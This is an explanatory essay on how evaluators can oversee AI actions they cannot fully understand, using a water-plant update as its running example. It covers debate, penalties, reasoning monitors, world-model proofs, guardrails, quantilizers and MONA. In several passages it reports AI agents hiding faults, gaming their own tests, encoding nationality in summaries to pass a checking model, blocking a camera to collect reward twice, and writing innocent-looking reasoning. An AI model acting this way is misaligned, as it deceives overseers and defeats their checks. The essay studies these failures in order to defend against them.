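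Milgrom proved that if the buyer draws sensible conclusions from each report, the salesman reveals everything that matters. Suppose five suppliers offer the city updates with a 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% chance of a dosing fault. Ignoring the security hole, the updates are worth 315, 255, 195, 135 and 75 million litres. Each supplier can prove its figure, and the city pays more for updates it values more highly. If all five stayed silent, the city would value each update at the average, 195, so the first two suppliers would gain by proving their figures. The average of the rest would then be 135, so the third supplier would prove its figure too, and then the fourth. The supplier of the worst update gains nothing by speaking, but the city can infer its figure because it is the only one still silent.

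The general proof is that no salesman will accept a buyer's estimate lower than his facts justify, because he can always reveal them all. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so if no estimate is too low, none can be too high either.

The argument works only for facts that the salesman can prove. Test records qualify because the city can repeat the tests. But no supplier can prove that its product has no faults at all, so a city that treated the lack of such proof as bad news would reject every supplier.

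The buyer must also know what the salesman could have reported. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a salesman whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He keeps silent when he knows that quality is low, and the buyer can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has no clear result to report, so some information always stays hidden.

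Suppose that 5% of updates are faulty, and that half of all suppliers' tests are conclusive. Suppliers with good results show them, and the others say nothing. An update without results then has a 9.5% chance of being faulty and a net value of +29 million litres, so the city accepts it. This means it accepts every update that a supplier knows to be faulty. If 90% of tests were conclusive, an update without results would have a 34% chance of being faulty, and the city would refuse it. So the city has to know how thoroughly its suppliers test. It could require them to register every test before running it.

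Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of these. A supplier with 1,000 test results will show a busy evaluator its ten best. These ten are still informative, since better updates tend to have better top results, but the evaluator needs to know that the supplier chose them from 1,000.

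Asking more informed agents can leave the evaluator worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* for cases where proving a fact takes money or effort. Each agent may then reveal less because the others might reveal the fact.

An AI system trained on people's scores resembles Milgrom's salesman less than a supplier does, because it can give false answers and nobody has a list of what it knows.

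### Paying for explanations

Christiano considered rewarding the agent directly for information. The agent would propose an action with an explanation, and its reward would be the evaluator's score for the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation was. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), William Saunders pointed out that if a good explanation would lower the score, the agent does better to withhold it, or to choose a different action that is easy to explain but not necessarily good.

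Suppose the city scores updates in millions of litres and adds a bonus of up to 100 for explaining what an update does. It gives 165 to an update it knows nothing specific about. A supplier who knows of a dosing fault therefore scores 165 by keeping quiet and at most −2,585 by explaining the fault. The bonus would have to exceed 2,850 for explaining the fault to score higher. But with a bonus that large, suppliers could write faulty updates just to collect the bonus for explaining the faults.

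A small bonus can also distort the choice of action. An update worth 165 with a simple explanation worth 10 earns less than an update worth 100 with a fascinating explanation worth 90. Christiano warned in his comment on Arbital that the agent would choose actions because they were rich in information.

Saunders suggests that the evaluator score each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations, and reward explanations only for new information. The first time an agent finds an action that looks good but isn't, it does best to propose the action and explain the trick, because it earns a high score for both. If it repeats the trick, it earns little for the action or the explanation. The city would have to reward the agent for the first faulty update as if the update were sound, but wouldn't have to install it.

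This works only if each explanation helps the evaluator recognise a whole class of tricks. Saunders adds that training becomes harder when each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, and that an agent may learn to perform a trick long before it learns to explain it. In the meantime, the evaluator can't tell that anything is wrong.

### Rare detection and large penalties

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, makes another proposal, based on Jeremy Bentham's principle that punishments should be more severe when they are less certain. The evaluator needs a check that has some chance, however small, of exposing a cheat. Suppose that cheating gains *g*, that the check exposes it with probability *d*, and that a cheat who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. Cheating then has a negative expected value if

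P > g × (1 − d) / d

For a gain of 1 and a detection chance of 1 in 1,000, the penalty must exceed 999 to deter cheating. An evaluator who compares each manuscript with one random novel out of ten million needs a penalty of about ten million times the gain. Even the cheat in Christiano's oracle model can be deterred if the evaluator guesses one 160-bit string and imposes a penalty of about 1.5 × 10^48 when the guess happens to expose the shortcut.

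Saunders assumes that the evaluator can describe a set of checks that always includes one that can expose the cheat, and that the agent understands the penalty. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty. If it cheats 500 times with a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection each time, there is a 61% chance that nobody catches it, in which case it will have learned that cheating works. In the oracle model, it would almost never experience the penalty.

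A human supplier can understand a penalty without experiencing it, but may be unable to pay it. If hiding a fault saves a firm $50,000 and the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, the penalty has to be about $50 million to deter this. A firm worth $5 million can lose at most that, so its expected loss is only $5,000.

Large penalties also affect agents that don't intend to cheat. Saunders imagines an agent that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post and doesn't have time to read the whole library. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent writes about the blog post to avoid the penalty, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

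### Reading the agent's reasoning

Better detection allows smaller penalties. If reading the agent's reasoning exposes nine cheats in ten, the penalty need only exceed 0.11 times the gain.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who reads this reasoning may learn which alternatives the model rejected, where it was uncertain, and whether it had memorized part of the answer, as a model had in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

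As in the oracle model, the record has to be readable and complete, but a model can do part of its work without writing it down. If the evaluator gives higher scores to reasoning that looks innocent, training will favour models that write it, whether or not they behave any better.

Even if one model's reasoning is useful to an evaluator, the next model's may be less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of its GPT-6 Astra model had decreased, meaning it was harder for an observer to tell what the model was doing from evidence such as its reasoning.

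### Two agents and a judge

All these methods ask the agent to supply evidence against its own proposal, whereas in a debate a rival supplies it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

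For example, someone asks two agents where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent attacks the weakest point of what the other has just said instead of listing everything about either place, so the judge hears a single line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones. If both agents are strong, how this line ends is evidence about how the others would end.

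A rival has a reason to reveal a dosing fault, and can often prove it with one input. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a dispute narrows. A reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step, which uses a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the working system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only which version it runs.

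Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show where this is true.

### How longer debates reach PSPACE

The theoretical case for debate is that each additional statement lets the same judge settle harder questions. The judge in the table can simulate the water plant only once, which takes polynomial time.

| Statements | Question | What the judge simulates | Class |
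|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does this list of commands fill the reservoir? | The commands | P |
| One | Does any combination of failures empty the reservoir? | The combination that Alice names | NP |
| Two | Does any pump schedule keep the reservoir full under every combination of failures? | Alice's schedule with the failures that Bob names | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number | Can an operator keep the reservoir full against an intruder who answers every move? | All the moves, in order | PSPACE |

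In the third row, if a safe schedule exists, Alice names it and no reply from Bob can defeat it. If none exists, Bob can find a combination of failures that defeats whatever she names. With more statements, the two continue to alternate. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will get the right answer if both sides play perfectly. The proof uses an older theorem that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a game of this kind with polynomially many moves.

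Debate can also settle questions about counting, such as those in PP. Alice states how many of the plant's 2^60 combinations of working and broken components leave the city without water. She then splits this total into the combinations where the first pump works and those where it is broken. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that figure by whether the second pump works, and so on. After 60 rounds a single combination is left, and the judge simulates it. Irving and colleagues use this procedure to count prime numbers.

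The judge's work is now easy, but Alice still has to know the count, and Bob has to know which of her figures is false. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The procedure for checking a long simulation fails if the simulation involves chance. A dishonest agent can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. At the water plant, she could describe a year in which believable weekly rainfall adds up to a wildly improbable total.

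### Experiments with debate

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only four or six pixels. Two AI agents saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar could change her story | With debate, if the liar had to name a digit first |
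|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the benefit came from making the liar commit in advance. The judge in this experiment never changed and couldn't be flattered or confused by language.

Later experiments used people and language models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued about a text that the judge hadn't read, and could back up their claims with quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated similar questions. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges.

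In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions. The judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

In the reading experiments, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had the text, and quotations, like pixels, are hard to fake. These experiments are therefore good evidence that debate can extract a fact when a debater can show it to the judge, but weaker evidence about agents whose advantage is better reasoning.

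### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant something else, so the rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. But Barnes and Christiano found no way to stop a tactic they called obfuscated arguments.

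Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses one of the ranges, his opponent splits it in two as well, and he faces the same problem again.

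The honest debater might convince a judge that factors are hard to find, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. But they constructed similar arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer. After doing this many times, she has probably relied on several important false claims, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

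One debater says that a long argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge also can't reject all long arguments with no known flaw, because honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they contain a mistake too.

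The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes agents with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debater could verify with that power. They also observe that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in a claim even though they couldn't write out a complete argument for it that a layperson could check.

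### A debater who states probabilities

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These debates also work for AI systems that behave randomly. However, an agent making a claim has to write out the whole argument for it. For software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works.

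Prover-estimator debate, the protocol from 2025, lets the agents examine only part of the argument and doesn't require anyone to locate the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
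4. She divides that claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for these. If they imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, she gains points in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
5. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces Bob's probabilities in the last round.

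Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore earns very little, although Bob never found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let *d* be the number of times Alice divides a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. If she can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable enough, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob who needs only moderately more computing power can limit her expected reward to

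(probability that her answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by computing more. Apart from η, she can earn more only by being right more often.

Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But an update is free of faults only if every part is, so ρ is 10 for an update with ten parts and 1,000 for one with 1,000 parts. Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument, even if she is right. This makes the protocol cautious, but the city might have to give up many sound updates.

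A high ρ also slows training, which takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of times Alice divides her claims. If ρ is 4, that is about 1,000 debates for five divisions and about a million for ten. The limit on Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims he has to consider at once. Dividing each claim into ten parts instead of two raises that limit by a factor of about 84 million.

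The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the right answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. The theorem had to be corrected because an earlier version defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, according to the July 2026 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

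### Can the judge tell who is right?

A common objection to debate is that it requires a judge who can tell which side is right, and such a judge might not need the debate. Advocates reply that the judge only has to settle the small claim at the end, just as an amateur Go player who could never choose a professional's moves can still count the score at the end of a game.

But Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people can do the equivalent in an argument. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debate about a long mathematical proof might end with an inference between concepts the judge has never heard of. And if a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, a judge who examines one piece may learn little about the conclusion. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a final claim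 before the honest side could win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and letting agents win by showing that a question is too hard to settle. A judge could then at least decline to approve the action. But debate can't reveal a fault that neither agent knows about, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same faults.

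When the judge knows the utility function, the agents can only dispute what will happen, not which outcome is better. Some of the relevant facts are easy to check, such as the version of a software library. But Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Two agents may agree about every line of the update and still disagree about whether the chance of a dry summer is 5% or 20%. They can show the judge past weather records, but not next summer's weather.

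## Can an action be approved without working out all its consequences?

If nobody can determine how likely a dry summer is, the city may never be able to reliably estimate the update's net value. It could instead ask an easier question, such as whether the update might spoil a month's water, or try the update in one district.

The most obvious shortcut is to refuse any action that nobody understands. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. He also thinks competition makes refusing harder, because people who go slowly fall behind.

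Suppose the city receives 100 updates like the one in the example, and its engineers don't understand 40 of them. If 5% of those 40 have a dosing fault, refusing them all gives up an expected 6,600 million litres, or 66 days' supply. Refusing them all is better only if more than 10.5% of them are faulty. Other shortcuts also rule out good actions, so an evaluator has to weigh this loss against any protection they give.

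### Proof within a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a mathematical proof of safety, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Their design has three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
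- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the situations that the world model covers.

At the water plant, the specification might require chlorine to stay between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre. The world model would describe how chlorine responds to dose, flow and temperature, and how far each can vary. The supplier would have to prove that the new software keeps chlorine within the limits for every combination of values in those ranges. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check it. An honest supplier would then have a short proof that its update is safe.

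The proof covers fewer consequences than a calculation of net value would. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that an agent that has satisfied it gains nothing by searching for more extreme plans. An update that changes nothing can therefore pass, while an update worth 300 million litres fails if chlorine might drift slightly above the limit for one minute a year.

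A proof also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for *n* steps in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A year has 8,760 hours. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the formula guarantees only a 92% chance of a safe year. To bring the yearly risk below 0.1%, the chance of an error in any hour has to be less than about 1 in 8.8 million.

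Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Approving it for a week with the same model carries a risk of about 0.17%. But 52 weekly approvals carry the same total risk as a single approval for a year, unless the city compares the model's predictions with what happened and corrects the model in the meantime.

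Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a program could reason with, and even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the models of biology some proposals need would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

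Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can allow for every way the plant's staff might behave instead of predicting what they will do. A proof that has to hold for all of them is more reliable but harder to obtain. They also argue that an AI system can only carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably if accurate models of the world are possible. Even if so, such a model could exist inside the AI system in a form that people can't read, like the predictor's knowledge of the diamond in the vault. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

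A good record of predictions doesn't prove that a model is safe to use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that errors can also come from observations, memory, the evaluation of plans or later updates to the model. A model that predicts chlorine correctly in nearly every hour could still be wrong about the conditions that a new controller creates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems should learn models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction, but this is still mostly a research goal.

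### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

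The plan has changed a great deal. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

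Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple as director of the programme, which is due to end in 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

These decisions were responses to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they aren't evidence that nobody can model a water plant well enough. But the programme will now produce less evidence that such modelling is possible. It is easier to start with software, because engineers can describe a computer much more completely than a city. Ammann cites an American military project in which components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

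One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration is a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect internet connections in infrastructure such as water systems. The firewall might keep intruders out of a water plant, but it couldn't help the city judge whether a new dosing schedule is good.

The revised plan also gives a useful example of a specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose again that a security hole in the old software gives an intruder a 10% chance of spoiling a month's water, and that the update closes the hole but has a 5% chance of causing a dosing fault. A limit relative to doing nothing would allow the update, while a rule against any action with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would reject it and leave the city with twice the risk.

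### The most cautious plausible theory

A proof needs a world model, but the evaluator may have several and not know which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the evaluator to someone consulting a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. One of them has the correct theory, but the evaluator doesn't know who. If the evaluator averages their estimates of the risk, the other members may outweigh the one who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, the true risk can't exceed that estimate, but a single eccentric member can block every action.

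Bengio and colleagues therefore ignore theories that the evidence makes too implausible and take the highest estimate among the rest. Suppose the city has three theories about the update:

| Theory | Probability, given the evidence | Chance of a dosing fault if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The code is sound | 90% | 0.05% |
| It handles one type of sensor badly | 9% | 2% |
| It misjudges demand in summer | 1% | 40% |

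The average chance of a fault is about 0.6%, so the update has a net value of 296 million litres. The cautious method keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it drops the theory about summer demand and estimates the risk at 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 40%. A city that refused whenever this estimate was above 10.5% would then reject the update and forgo the 296 million litres.

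The choice of α determines how strong the guarantee is. Let δ be the chance of error that the evaluator will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the probability the true theory had before any evidence)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method never drops the true theory, so its estimate of the risk is never too low. If the true theory started with a probability of one in 1,000 and the evaluator wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. An evaluator who takes many theories seriously must therefore keep some very improbable ones.

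The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. DiGiovanni's argument about outcomes nobody has thought of is a reason to doubt that assumption for complicated actions. The evaluator must also calculate how probable each theory is, which can rarely be done exactly.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among a machine's ten levers up to 25 times. Each pull earns a reward, but a reward above a certain size blows up the machine and ends the game. The machine has one of 1,024 possible settings, which the agent learns about from its rewards. A program called a guardrail checks each pull and blocks it if the estimated risk is too high.

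When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely blew up the machine but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than one that averaged over the theories. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious method to averaging in a game this simple, where the true theory is always one of those considered.

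Even a guardrail given the true setting failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk on every pull. Someone who takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so the risk limit for a single action has to depend on how many actions will follow.

The method can't distinguish harm from a record of harm. As long as the plant's records are accurate, a theory about unsafe water and a theory about records of unsafe water fit the evidence equally well. Keeping both theories offers some protection, because under the first, tampering with the records can count as harm. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the program that estimates the risk. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that makes such estimates without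 pursuing goals of its own.

### Choosing at random among ordinary actions

An evaluator who can't recognise a disastrous action might still know that such actions are rare. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a kind of agent, called a quantilizer, that uses this knowledge. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, describes the danger of an agent that maximises an incomplete utility function. An agent given the task of making money on the stock market, for example, may give no weight to whether it causes a crash. Errors in the agent's world model create a similar danger even when the utility function is complete.

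A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the updates that a typical supplier might write. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random. Suppose there are a million equally likely updates, one of which would poison the city, and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer picks from the 10,000 highest-ranked updates. Even if the disastrous update is among them, the chance of picking it is only 1 in 10,000. An agent that always picked the highest-ranked update would choose the disastrous one if it ranked first.

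The general limit follows from the definition. Let *g(a)* be the probability of action *a* under ordinary circumstances and *c(a)* its cost, which can't be negative. The kept actions have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to one. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, and therefore

expected cost = sum of c(a) × g(a)/q over the kept actions ≤ (1/q) × (ordinary expected cost)

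If *q* is 0.01 and an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's action has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. The evaluator doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous or why. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent that makes one such choice every day for 30 years could be expected to cause about one disaster in the worst case.

The drawback is that the agent seldom does anything exceptional. If the values of a million updates follow a normal distribution and the ranking is accurate, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.7 standard deviations better than an ordinary update, while the best of the million is about 4.9 better. A brilliant idea that ordinary suppliers would have one time in a billion has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen. Lowering *q* makes better results more likely but weakens the guarantee in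 the same proportion.

The guarantee is also weak if ordinary actions have large expected costs. Suppose each ordinary action has a distant effect worth plus or minus one million, at even odds, as in the argument about cluelessness. The good and bad effects cancel out on average, but the limit counts only the costs, which average 500,000. With *q* at 0.01, the limit on expected cost is then 50 million.

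A city can't apply the method to a single proposal that the supplier has already selected. It would have to collect many ordinary updates, rank them and draw one itself. If malicious suppliers wrote many of those updates, their average harm would no longer be low.

### Approving one step at a time

Some harmful plans consist of steps that look acceptable on their own. An agent might disable an alarm and later do something the alarm would have detected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, success at the end of a task rewards the earlier steps that made it possible, so an agent can learn such plans even if no human understands them.

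*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by training an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. This reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that would raise its reward several steps later.

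Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in three experiments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned lower scores on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then approved or rejected them from its summaries. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
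- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

In the loan experiment, a second language model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality. The model with ordinary training quickly learned to pass this check, so an evaluator who relied on it would have approved the summaries.

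The overseer's judgement has to be independent of the results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each task, and the outcome determined the summary's score. The hidden messages came back, because the copy could respond to them. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings made with hindsight helped the shoppers, but the chatbot couldn't influence the simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect ratings made in advance to be safer for very capable agents, which may find ways to affect whatever measures their success.

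MONA doesn't help with a trick that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The steps therefore have to be small enough that none can do unacceptable harm without the overseer noticing. A complete rewrite of the plant's software would be too large a step, so the city would have to ask for a series of small changes. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from carrying out harmful plans it learned in some other way.

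The method can also prevent an agent from learning excellent plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA overseer would probably have given that move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. Their experiments used the grid world and a small language model on two-step tasks, so they don't show how much performance a more capable system would lose on long projects.

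### Trying the action and watching what happens

When people don't fully understand an action, they usually try it on a small scale first. Suppose one district, with 1% of the city's demand, has its own dosing controller. The city could install the update there for a month. A fault would spoil 30 million litres instead of 3,000 million, and the city could then restore the old software. Delaying the update elsewhere would mean losing benefits equivalent to about 30 million litres.

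The table gives the net value in millions of litres, excluding the security hole. In the third column, the trial reveals 90% of faults. In the last, no fault shows up until after the trial, when the whole city has the update.

| Chance of a fault | Install everywhere at once | Trial first, most faults show up | Trial first, faults show up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 165 | 254 | 135 |
| 20% | −285 | 159 | −315 |

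If most faults show up during the trial, a trial can justify an update that the city should otherwise refuse. The update is then worth trying until the chance of a fault reaches about 45%, compared with 10.5% without a trial. The engineers don't have to understand the code. But if faults show up only later, the trial delays the benefits without protecting anyone.

Trials work best for actions that people repeat many times, because the lessons from one attempt apply to the next. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing a human to intervene. This suggests that it fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. Other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An agent that can recognise a trial may also behave differently during it.

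Being able to stop an action isn't always enough to prevent harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. A city could restore its old water-system software within minutes, but it couldn't undo the harm to people who had already drunk unsafe water. Both the car's owner and the city need to detect a problem before it causes serious damage.

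A trial can't replace working out an action's consequences if the harm appears after the trial ends. A diet that causes heart disease after 30 years will pass a one-year trial. People also can't learn from a first failure that is irreversible and affects everyone, which Yudkowsky expects with a sufficiently powerful AI system. Small trials help only if the full-scale action behaves in the same way, and a weak AI system may have no opportunity to do what a more powerful one could.

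An evaluator that refuses every action that might do irreversible harm can still do such harm by waiting. If the old software has the security hole, each month of delay adds about 25 million litres to the expected loss.
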